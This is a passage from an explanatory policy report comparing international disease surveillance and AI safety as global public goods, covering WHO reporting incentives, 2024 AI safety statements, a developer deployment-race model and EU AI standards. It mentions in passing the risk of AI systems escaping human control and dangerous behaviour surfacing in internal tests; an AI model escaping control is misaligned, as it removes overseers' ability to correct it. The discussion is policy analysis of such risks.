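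A government that doesn't want to report also has less reason to look for outbreaks, and this complicates the usual remedy of paying for laboratories. Laxminarayan and Malani find that a surveillance grant mostly replaces money the government would have spent anyway, and adds to surveillance only if it is larger than that amount. In the poorest countries, which would have spent very little, most of a grant should therefore add to surveillance. The WHO can make a grant conditional on seeing the test results, which usually produces more reports, but a government that would rather stay silent may cut its own testing in response.

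Punishing concealment doesn't work well in the model. The WHO learns of the concealment only once there is an epidemic, and by then the country has already lost much of its trade, so a further penalty adds little.

Suspicion, on the other hand, encourages reporting. Suppose importers fear an outbreak in a country that reports nothing, so that it still has a probability λ of suffering the same trade loss, S. Reporting then adds an expected loss of only (1 − λ) × S. If S is 400 and λ is 30%, this is 280, less than the 300 that the help is worth, so the government now reports.

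Laxminarayan and Malani suggest that the WHO could build on this by auditing countries' negative test results. Imagine five countries whose chances of an outbreak are 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% and 80%. Importers know only the average, 40%, and treat all five as if they had that risk. The three countries at or below the average have reason to admit auditors. The remaining two average 65%, so the country at 50% now gains from an audit too, and only the riskiest country refuses. This assumes that auditors never miss an outbreak and that importers believe them.

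In a later, less technical article, Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) favour compensating countries for the losses they suffer from reporting outbreaks, but oppose limits on sanctions, especially sanctions imposed for fear of undetected outbreaks. Limiting that kind of sanction would make it less risky for a country not to report an outbreak.

There is some evidence that governments behave this way. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, studied how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness, and not only weak capacity, affected the timing. According to the National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009), unofficial reports placed a dangerous avian flu in Indonesia in August 2003, but the government declared it only on 25 January 2004. Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia also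 declared outbreaks that month. The virus is very unlikely to have reached all these countries at once, and the Council blames the delays on both poor diagnostic facilities and political pressure.

The Council also observes that medical help is often worth several orders of magnitude less than the trade a country loses by reporting an outbreak. If help were the only reward, most exporting countries would not report outbreaks. Yet Peru reported its cholera. The Council attributes this to Peru's wish to be known as a reliable country, a motive that Laxminarayan and Malani leave out.

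They also treat the government as a single decision-maker. In central Java, small poultry keepers were afraid to report sick birds because officials might then also cull their neighbours' flocks within 2 to 5 kilometres. Money for the health ministry would not have removed that fear, but prompt compensation for every farmer who lost birds might have reduced it.

### Smallpox, SARS and COVID-19

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century. The WHO intensified its eradication campaign in 1967. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign began with mass vaccination but came to rely on finding outbreaks quickly. Local teams searched for patients, isolated them and vaccinated the people around them to stop the virus from spreading.

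The vaccine-making knowledge and the search methods were intermediate global public goods, and the teams' work was a complementary activity in each country. The final good, eradication, came only when the last country had eliminated smallpox. Until then, countries long free of the disease still had to guard against imported cases.

Biology made smallpox easier to eradicate. The disease has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and the vaccine gives long protection and survives heat. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign despite the Cold War. In the International Task Force's volume, Barrett suggests that eradicating smallpox may have brought a higher return than any other single public investment, but doubts that similar opportunities will come again.

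During the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), international disease control lacked a timely official report. Health authorities in Guangdong told China's health ministry about a cluster of cases in November 2002. According to Laxminarayan and Malani, China did not inform the WHO until February 2003 and kept WHO teams out of Guangdong until April. In late February, a doctor from the province spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, including a tourist from Toronto, a flight attendant from Singapore and a businessman who travelled on to Vietnam.

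According to the Transparency Policy Project, news of the outbreak first came through phone and internet messages and ProMED-mail, a private reporting service. These messages led the WHO to question China, which then acknowledged the outbreak. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. SARS reached about thirty countries and killed more than 700 people, but governments had it under control by June. Unofficial reports had partly made up for the missing official one, and national efforts to isolate patients succeeded.

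The response to COVID-19 failed in many countries even after the warning had arrived. Chinese officials again held back information in the first weeks. But scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and on 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency, then its highest level of alert. At the time, it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. Every government could use the genome and the alert for free, but many waited until March to take strong measures.

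### Stronger rules, fewer members and less money

Since the pandemic, states have mainly worked on the shared rules. They amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the changes have bound most of them since September 2025. The amendments add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority to coordinate its implementation of the Regulations.

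In May 2025 the World Health Assembly also adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but left an annex for later negotiation. The annex is supposed to settle how states share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. According to Club de Madrid, countries of the Global South want predictable access to vaccines and transfers of technology, while countries with large pharmaceutical industries often stress intellectual property and voluntary arrangements.

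This dispute is directly relevant to the reporting condition in Laxminarayan and Malani's model. A state gains little by sharing a sample if it then cannot obtain the vaccine. Indonesia withheld avian flu samples for this reason in 2007. An annex that guaranteed access would increase the reward for disclosure, so it could improve surveillance more than another duty to report would.

The WHO has lost members and money. The United States, long its largest state funder, gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later, and Argentina has announced its withdrawal. A country that leaves can still free ride on the WHO's published outbreak notices. The Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had proposed. Even before these cuts, the WHO had limited control over its spending. In 2017 Moon, Røttingen and Frenk estimated that donors had earmarked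 about 80% of its budget, then roughly $2 billion a year.

Governments can complete an intermediate good such as the International Health Regulations while protection from pandemics stays the same or even declines. The Regulations contribute to that protection only where a laboratory can detect an outbreak, a government is willing to report it, and other governments act on the warning. An official who counts treaties or published standards would record progress whether or not any of this happens.

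### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The same gap between rules and results could occur in AI governance, but other lessons from disease control apply less well. An outbreak can begin almost anywhere people live close to animals, so weak surveillance in any country can endanger the rest. Accidents during the development of frontier AI can start only in the few countries that host developers, as in the three-state example, though misuse of a finished system could happen in many places.

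Outbreaks are also easier for outsiders to notice than dangerous behaviour by an AI system. Patients in Guangdong told their friends, and the news spread by phone. If an AI system behaves dangerously in a company's internal test, there may be no victims and no rumours for news-scanning software to detect. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's own disclosure or a regulator's right to inspect.

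Eradication has no close equivalent in AI governance either. Almost nobody wanted to keep smallpox, whereas companies and governments want powerful AI systems and gain money or influence from them. Controlling the danger means restricting or changing something valuable, so developers will often object.

Finally, a government that reports an outbreak can expect doctors, medicines and laboratory support from abroad, but no international body like the WHO is ready to help a government fix a serious failure in a domestic AI system. Disclosing such a failure also risks embarrassment and lost business, so it would bring most of the disadvantages of disclosure in Laxminarayan and Malani's model without the reward of outside help.

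## Reduced catastrophic risk as the final good

"AI safety" can mean a condition in which AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or the work people do to reach that condition, such as testing. Only the condition is a final good. In 2024, four groups published documents that linked AI to global public goods, and most of them applied the term "global public good" to inputs.

### Four answers from 2024

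In September 2024, AI scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Venice for three days as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants looked for ways to enforce the "red lines" for AI development drawn at an earlier meeting in Beijing.

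IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that AI safety is a global public good because loss of human control over AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It proposes reducing these risks through emergency agreements between states, independent research on verifying safety claims, and a requirement that developers of the most capable models present a "safety case" (a documented argument that the model is safe) before deployment.

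*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the most detailed comparison of the four documents. It interprets the Venice statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the public good. A simpler reading is that the signatories meant the reduced risk itself, since they justify the label by the reach of the risks and recommend the protocols as ways to avert them. On that reading, the Venice statement is the only one of the four that names the outcome as the public good.

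Later that month, after a meeting at the United Nations, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the Institute for Advanced Study published. Most of its ten points concern shared knowledge, such as joint research and open science, so Blomquist and colleagues list scientific understanding as its public good. But the phrase "global public good" appears only in the third point, where it describes AI itself and its uses in health and education. AI systems fit the definition poorly, because their owners can withhold them and chip time used by one person is unavailable to others.

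The third document is the *AI Safety as Global Public Goods Working Report*, which Wang, Jia, Zhao and colleagues released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, and treats governance capabilities as the shared resource because states can learn from each other's policies.

The fourth is *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. It groups its proposals under common understanding (including a scientific panel), common ground (including an exchange for technical standards) and common benefits (including a fund for countries that lack computing power). Its summary uses "global public good" for pooled scientific knowledge. The report concentrates on near-term opportunities and risks, and it aims to spread AI's benefits as much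 as to prevent harm. The Advisory Body expects that states may need "harder functions" such as verification and enforcement if the risks become more acute.

| Document | What it treats as the public good | Role in reducing catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | AI safety | Final good if it means the condition, input if it means the measures |
| Manhattan Declaration | Scientific understanding; in its wording, AI itself | Input; AI itself is also the source of the risk |
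| Shanghai working report | Governance capabilities | Input, much of it national |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | Scientific knowledge, standards, capacity and infrastructure | Several inputs, which also serve economic development |

### When a government takes an input for the outcome

Confusing intermediate goods with the final good affects how governments set targets. The Venice signatories want governments and philanthropists to finance safety and verification research. In one copy of their statement, they ask for "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development, while the version printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets a target of a third. Governments could meet either target by paying for research that has no effect on catastrophic risk. The safety case is closer to an outcome target because, in Gardels's version, the developer must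 show that its system has a low probability of causing harm.

Governments will still be tempted to set input targets because the outcome is hard to measure. Nobody can observe directly whether the chance of an unprecedented event has fallen from 5% to 3%. Spending and completed tests are easier to count, and governments need some evidence of this kind, but they should stop relying on a measure once they have reason to think it no longer tracks the risk.

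Mistaking scientific understanding for the final good can also lead governments to rely on the wrong supplier. One excellent institute that published all its findings might provide enough understanding, but reducing catastrophic risk also requires the governments that host AI developers to act on those findings.

Treating safety techniques as the final good can also mislead governments about openness. They will want to share every technique, but lowering risk requires first asking whether a technique could help somebody build a more dangerous system.

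### The Oxford and Carnegie paper

Blomquist and colleagues try to avoid such mistakes by separating a "core universal good" from the tools that help provide it. For the climate, the core good is stable environmental conditions, and agreements to cut emissions are a tool. They also ask what people need access to and what they need freedom from. In their technical framing of AI, people need access to testing frameworks and freedom from catastrophic failures. The core good can be public even if some of the tools are not.

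They apply this scheme to seven possible framings of AI and public goods but decline to say which is best. Four come from the 2024 documents, and participants in a workshop that December suggested the other three, one of which makes human agency the core good.

They don't always separate the core good from the tools for producing it. They list "disease prevention" among the tools for global health, although the absence of pandemics is also the good those tools are meant to produce. They also describe safe development as a possible global public good, but then define AI safety as "the measures and mechanisms" that prevent harm, which makes it one of the tools.

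The paper concludes that AI involves several layers of public goods. The technical layer contains the safety and reliability of AI systems, along with open-source tools for testing them. The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding and governance capabilities, though the paper allows that these may be tools. The institutional layer contains governance frameworks and procedures for responding to incidents. Any government can copy a written procedure, but applying it takes experts, who can work in only one place at a time.

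The layers are a useful inventory, but they don't separate final goods from intermediate ones. The technical layer includes both safe systems and the tools for testing them, even though the tools are a means to safe systems.

Blomquist and colleagues match different parts of safety work with different aggregation rules, though they assign none to the core good itself:

| Rule | Their example in AI | Their comparison |
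|---|---|---|
| Summation ("aggregate efforts") | Developing common standards for safety assessment | Controls on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |
| Weakest link | Basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI | Disease surveillance |
| Best shot | Breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) or robustness | None given |

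The first row is the least convincing. The paper calls for broad participation in standards partly to stop developers from moving to places with looser rules. But if developers can move freely, the loosest jurisdiction matters most, so adoption of the standards is closer to a weaker-link good than to a summation good.

They also recommend a "local first" path, in which national and regional rules come first and worldwide rules build on them. They cite aviation, food safety and nuclear power as precedents. In nuclear power, the Three Mile Island accident led to domestic reforms in the United States and later contributed to international standards. This path uses powers that governments already have and keeps responsibilities clear. The Venice signatories similarly want states to first set up domestic authorities that can respond to AI incidents, then coordinate those authorities, and in the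 longer term create an international regime that prevents the development of models posing global catastrophic risks.

The precedents are imperfect, however, because regulators in all three industries learned from accidents that did limited damage, and the damage from the first AI catastrophe may not be limited. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that the time for correcting mistakes may shrink or disappear once companies have deployed advanced systems. A local-first approach therefore suits ordinary incidents better than the extreme risks that most concern the Venice signatories. To address those extreme risks, governments would have to negotiate international rules while they build national ones.

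### Whether lower risk is a public good

A lower risk of catastrophe is non-rival. If an AI system becomes less likely to escape human control, people in Brazil are safer, and nobody in Kenya is less safe as a result.

Whether reduced catastrophic risk is non-excludable depends on the catastrophe. Nobody could exclude a country from the benefit of preventing a disaster that would have harmed all of humanity. But in a large cyberattack, a country with good defences might escape damage that its neighbours suffer. Such defences are national goods, or club goods if allies share them. Reducing the danger at its source is therefore the purest public good, because it protects even countries with no defences.

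Because the benefit is shared, even a careful developer will take too much risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers, in which the leader decides when to deploy. Let I be the cost of deployment, V the prize if it goes well, and π the probability that it does. If it goes badly, each developer loses D, whichever of them deployed the system. In a winner-takes-all race, a leader that counts only its own losses deploys when

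V ≥ [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

A planner who cared about both developers would wait until

V ≥ [I + 2 × (1 − π) × D] / π

If I is 10, D is 100 and π is 90%, the leader deploys for any prize above 22.2, but the planner would want at least 33.3. If ten parties each stood to lose 100, the planner's threshold would rise to 122.2. The calculation assumes that only the winner gains from deployment. If others also benefited, the planner would accept a smaller prize. Still, the leader, like the bank that makes risky loans, bears only part of the potential loss, so developers' voluntary caution will fall short even when it is sincere.

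### Which rule fits when a few states host the developers

World risk depends on the hazard in each country, as in the three-state example. Now suppose two states host nearly all frontier developers and have hazards of 8% and 4%. In each of twenty other countries, there is a 0.05% chance that somebody will cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI system. These numbers are invented, and the hazards are independent.

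| Change | World risk |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Both hosts halve their hazards | 6.9% |
| Only the riskier host halves its hazard | 8.8% |
| All twenty other countries remove their hazards completely | 11.7% |

A weighted sum fits best, with most of the weight on the hosts' efforts. The weakest-link rule would exaggerate the importance of the twenty other countries, whose complete success lowers world risk by less than one percentage point. The best-shot rule fits the discovery of a safety technique but not its use, because neither host can apply the technique inside the other's laboratories.

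This result can change. As in the three-state example, the riskier host would matter most if hazards overlapped, and developers who moved abroad would take their hazard with them. If a company released a dangerous model for anyone to download, the hazard would also grow in the other countries, and the rule would move towards weaker-link.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) points out that AI risks cross borders and that no nation can remain unaffected, and calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. That gives every state a claim to be heard, but only a few have to act to prevent an accident at a frontier developer.

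Having few hosts has advantages. Each would suffer heavily from a catastrophe, so each has a reason to reduce the risk whatever the rest of the world does. Blomquist and colleagues call such states a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. The hosts are also few enough to watch each other and to retaliate if one breaks an agreement, as the United States and Canada can on the Great Lakes.

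But they are also strategic competitors. According to the same paper, a state may hold back on safety if it fears that a rival will spend its resources on offensive capabilities instead.

Supply by a few hosts is also fragile, because when two states account for most of the total, one election can remove a large part of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 US order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement disappeared after a change of administration.

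The hosts may have good reason to make some decisions jointly as well as acting in parallel. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a scenario with two groups, each willing to expose the world to some risk to advance its own agenda. Both want to avoid a global disaster, but each agenda has only one supporter, so safety is "doubly represented" if they govern a system together. Joint governance works less well if both groups want to take the same gamble, for example because they fear a common rival.

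### Does a shared good dilute responsibility?

Blomquist and colleagues worry that the language of global public goods weakens the clear moral claim that leading AI companies and the states that host them should make their systems safe. If safety is everyone's task, companies can wait for an international agreement and governments can wait for each other.

This objection conflates those who benefit with those who must act. In the example with two hosts, halving the hosts' hazards lowers world risk more than six times as much as anything the twenty other countries can do. Calling the outcome global is consistent with assigning most of the work to two governments and a few companies. The Venice signatories similarly make frontier developers prove to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines.

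It is harder to decide who should pay. A company could argue that taxpayers should finance a public good. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may spend less on safety research if others expect them to share the results for free. Under the theory of externalities, which Long and Woolley prefer, the developer would instead pay to reduce a hazard it imposes on others. Public money could then fund research that is useful to everyone but that no single company would finance.

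### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also improves the systems it is meant to control. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, can help inspectors find faults and engineers build a stronger model. A state may then refuse to share its safety research for fear of helping a rival. Companies can also present ordinary improvements as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing".

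The paper treats some work as fairly easy to separate from capabilities, including incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. Reliability improvements and much research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are harder to separate. For sensitive results, it suggests trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure. Either would reduce the danger of sharing but also turn the research into a club good.

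The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) takes the objection further with the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls from a more dangerous height. Similarly, a safety measure might prevent small failures while an AI system grows more powerful, until a much worse failure occurs. If that worse failure is certain, the measure does more harm than good.

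The conclusion depends on that certainty. Suppose a system is sure to fail early without the measure and cause 10 units of harm, while any failure with the measure would come later and cause 100. The measure is then worth adopting if it brings the probability of failure below 10%. It may also give researchers time to find a better one.

Both versions of the objection apply to particular inputs. A technique that on balance raises the risk of catastrophe does not serve the final good, however many governments can use it. Anyone who regards the techniques themselves as the good cannot reject one for that reason.

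### Costs for states that did not create the risk

Poorer states might have to follow strict safety rules, or wait longer for useful AI, because of dangers that arise in richer ones. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, in which developing countries feared that emissions limits would slow their industrialisation. Those negotiations produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states have duties, but the duties differ between states.

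The weighted sum supports the same principle for AI. Uniform duties would be inefficient as well as unfair, because a country without frontier developers can do little to prevent an accident in a foreign laboratory. But such a country can reduce misuse at home, and richer states have a reason to help pay for the capacity to do so.

Differentiated duties do not fully protect poorer states from the downsides of caution, since delaying a new medical system in a host state also delays it everywhere else. Poorer states therefore have an interest in how cautious the hosts are, and could reasonably want either more caution or less. At present they have little say. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Blomquist and colleagues add that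 a promise of future abundance from AI is not a good enough reason for poorer countries to stop asking how that abundance will be distributed.

### Different final goods in 2026

Statements from 2026 show that governments and scientists still have different outcomes in mind. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes a voluntary declaration that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed. The declaration's priorities include social inclusion, workforce skills and resilient infrastructure, which are mostly means of distributing AI's benefits more widely.

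In July, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) began with the danger, as the Venice signatories had. It warned of profound risks from AI and nuclear weapons, and said that the world had missed its chance to avoid living in fear of nuclear annihilation.

In the same month, China's leader Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Experts in DigiChina's *Forum* discuss the speech and the establishment of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University (江, 2026) argues in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, a commentary on the speech, that AI should be a public resource for common development and not a monopoly of a few countries. Jiang recommends open-source code and wider sharing of technology, but also asks governments to give security equal weight.

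Lower risk and wider access are both reasonable final goods, but they can conflict. If a company releases a model openly, people in poor countries can use and adapt it, but so can anyone who wants to misuse it, and no government can recall the copies. Two states that both call AI a global public good may therefore disagree about whether a company should release its model.

Slowing AI development raises a similar conflict, because it could leave more time for safety research but would delay AI's benefits. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an article by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while the country's technology and policy communities are sceptical but do not reject the idea. The summary compares their reaction to the one in the United States.

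## Shared technical standards

Two governments that disagree about whether a company should release an AI model can still agree on how to test it and on what the terms in the test report mean. Technical standards record such agreements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, defines a standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". Standards are usually voluntary, but a legislature can give one legal force by referring to it in a law.

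### What an AI standard fixes

AI standards can fix at least four different things. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What terms mean | A "failure" is any run in which the system ignores an instruction to stop |
| Management process | Who in a company must do what | Somebody outside the development team approves each release |
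| Test procedure | How to measure a property | Run 500 tasks ten times each and report the share of failures |
| Risk threshold | The result that triggers a duty | No release if the system fails in more than 1% of runs |

Researchers can show that a test procedure is bad, for instance if it gives a different result each time, but they cannot show by experiment that 1% is the right threshold. That depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits of AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) counts thresholds among standards for processes and testing. Its classification also includes interface standards, which allow systems from different makers to work together.

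By 2024, standards bodies had worked mainly on vocabulary and were turning to management processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) thought that shared testing practices and incident response plans were ready to be standardised, but that methods for interpreting AI models needed further basic research first.

### How committees write standards

ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have had a joint AI committee, JTC 1/SC 42, since 2017. Each participating country has one national body and one vote. A national body proposes a standard, and if enough others approve the proposal, experts from the national delegations write a working draft. The committee circulates later drafts for comment and revises them until most members agree. The national bodies then vote, and ISO and IEC publish the text.

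Developing technical standards takes years. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months for an amendment to its vocabulary standard, with consultation on a draft due in October 2025 and publication a year later. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. SC 42 has still become more productive. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating countries and 6 published standards, and by August 2024 Fort counted 39 countries and 31 standards.

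Europe has its own standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which consist of 34 national bodies, according to Euronews (2025). They established a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. When the European Commission asks them for standards to support an EU law, the results are "harmonised standards". The European Commission described most of this process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

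1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts.
3. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to comments from national bodies and others, a stage called the Enquiry.
4. The national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

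Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it must then prove that its approach meets the requirement.

Governments order and approve harmonised standards, but private organisations write them. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They comment on drafts and explain the law, but the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content.

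### Why a standard is partly a club good

The text of a standard, like that of the International Health Regulations, is non-rival, and it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose ten countries each have their own test procedure. To accept each other's results, every pair would have to show that its two procedures are equivalent, which takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons. With one common procedure they need none, and an eleventh country can use the other ten's results as soon as it adopts the procedure.

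But ISO and IEC earn royalties from their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall, so Fort concludes that they fail to provide standards as a public good. In Kaul's terms, the text could be open to everyone but currently is not. A large company will hardly notice the price, but it might be a burden for a small company or a ministry in a poor country that needs dozens of standards. AI safety institutes do not depend on royalties, so they could publish their standards for free.

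Access to the drafting matters more than access to the finished text, because the drafters decide whose needs the standard will suit. Taking part requires experts who can attend meetings for years. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Bias baked in* (2025), reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google are deeply involved in writing Europe's AI standards, while independent experts and civil society are outnumbered and underfunded. CEN-CENELEC, in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), replies in effect that its committee, JTC 21, has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation. These claims could both be true, since companies can afford to send staff and may do most of the writing even in a committee open to everyone.

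Outsiders have trouble checking who is right because ongoing projects are confidential (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission which organisations the experts worked for, officials said they held no documents showing this. The group then complained to the Ombudsman, who in November 2026 called on the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

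### The EU's late standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Few of these systems could cause a global catastrophe, so standards for them mostly serve a different final good, the safety and rights of people in the EU. But these standards show what can happen when many national authorities depend on one shared text.

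| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt a faster procedure and aim for late 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard |
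| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products, originally August 2027 |

Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards organisations' limited resources, and a timetable that was tight from the start. JTC 21 also had to reach consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and parts of the AI Act had no counterpart in existing international standards.

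To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry went well, leaving any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus. This risk matters because consensus is the main reason companies and national bodies accept a text that a private committee wrote.

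The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*), about 18 months after the original deadline and eleven weeks after the duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to begin. The standard covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for keeping its systems within the law. Following it creates a presumption of conformity with only one article of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The remaining standards were still under development that month, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*.

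By then the EU had already postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says compliance had become harder than expected because the standards were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising companies and assessing their systems. According to IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange, the Commission had proposed making the start of the duties depend on the availability of standards or other support. Paul, Weiss notes in *Next stop on the digital omnibus* that legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if standards are still missing.

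It is impossible to say how much of the postponement was due to the standards alone. Some states would still have lacked authorities to enforce the rules even if the standards had been ready. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the late standards, while a practical obstacle, gave them a convenient argument. *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (IAPP, 2026) quotes an industry association that cited the missing guidance and standards as grounds for postponing enforcement.

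Companies were not legally required to wait for a harmonised standard, but without one, each would have had to devise its own interpretation of the law and defend it, perhaps before authorities that disagreed with each other. As in the three-state example, national capacity achieved little without a good shared method, so even a member state that had prepared its authority on time had to wait.

However, enforcement under the same Act does not always have to wait for a standard. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which include the frontier systems most relevant to catastrophic risk, have had duties since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Yet by October 2026 it had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It refers developers to a Code of Practice instead, although following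 the code does not create a presumption of conformity. Such a substitute is easier to use when one central body supervises a few developers. High-risk systems come from far more companies, and many national authorities have to judge them consistently.

Fixed dates put pressure on the committees, but if the remaining standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026. A fallback text would make legislators less dependent on the committees finishing on time, and would be most useful if it were ready before the next deadline. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions".

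### Three groups that could write AI safety standards

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that the institutes' expertise and funding could make standard-setting better and faster. Fort considers three options for how they could work with others on standards. The first is to work with the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, an agreement on safe AI from a summit in May 2024. The signatories are the EU and ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Korea. The second is to bring the United States and China together, with or without the other signatories. The third is for the institutes to advise their countries' delegations to the ISO/IEC committee.

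| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Processes and testing, such as safety thresholds |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Processes, such as incident response plans |
| ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary and interfaces |

"Speed" in the table is Fort's "responsiveness", which includes how readily a group would revise its standards. Legitimacy means that a broad range of countries and interested parties take part and endorse the result.

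These ratings are one analyst's judgments, and some are debatable. Fort writes that the Seoul group's exclusivity "might slightly decrease" its legitimacy, but rates the group low on legitimacy. The paper also suggests that the ISO/IEC committee could standardise methods of interpreting AI models. NIST thought these methods needed more research, so a slow committee with little specialist expertise seems poorly suited to standardising them.

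The Seoul option has come closest to having its own institution. An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, but its best-known work has been joint testing of AI models. Fort had warned that most institutes would need wider mandates to write standards. In 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so standards are at least part of its official purpose.

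The United States and China have not published a joint AI safety standard. Fort expected American suspicion of Chinese involvement in standard-setting to be the main barrier. Since February 2025 China has had a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the association is not a member of their network. Both countries still take part in the older international standards system. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the parent of the AI committee, listed both among the national bodies for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo.

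The ISO/IEC option needed no new institution. Its committee is the slowest of the three groups, but it is the one producing international standards. ISO now credits it with 59 standards that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which suggests that its output has grown well beyond the 31 that Fort counted.

Fort also suggests that the Seoul signatories could write a standard quickly and later submit it to the ISO/IEC committee for wider approval. This would give regulators something to use in the meantime. But countries outside the Seoul group, especially China, might resist a text they had no part in writing, so the drafters would do well to consult them early.

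### Which standards need a single text

The answer depends on what happens to other countries when one country uses a different text.

Setting vocabulary and interface standards is a coordination problem, like choosing a common language for pilots. No country gains by secretly using different definitions, so a single worldwide standard makes sense and needs almost no enforcement. The ISO/IEC committee suits this work because broad participation matters more here than speed.

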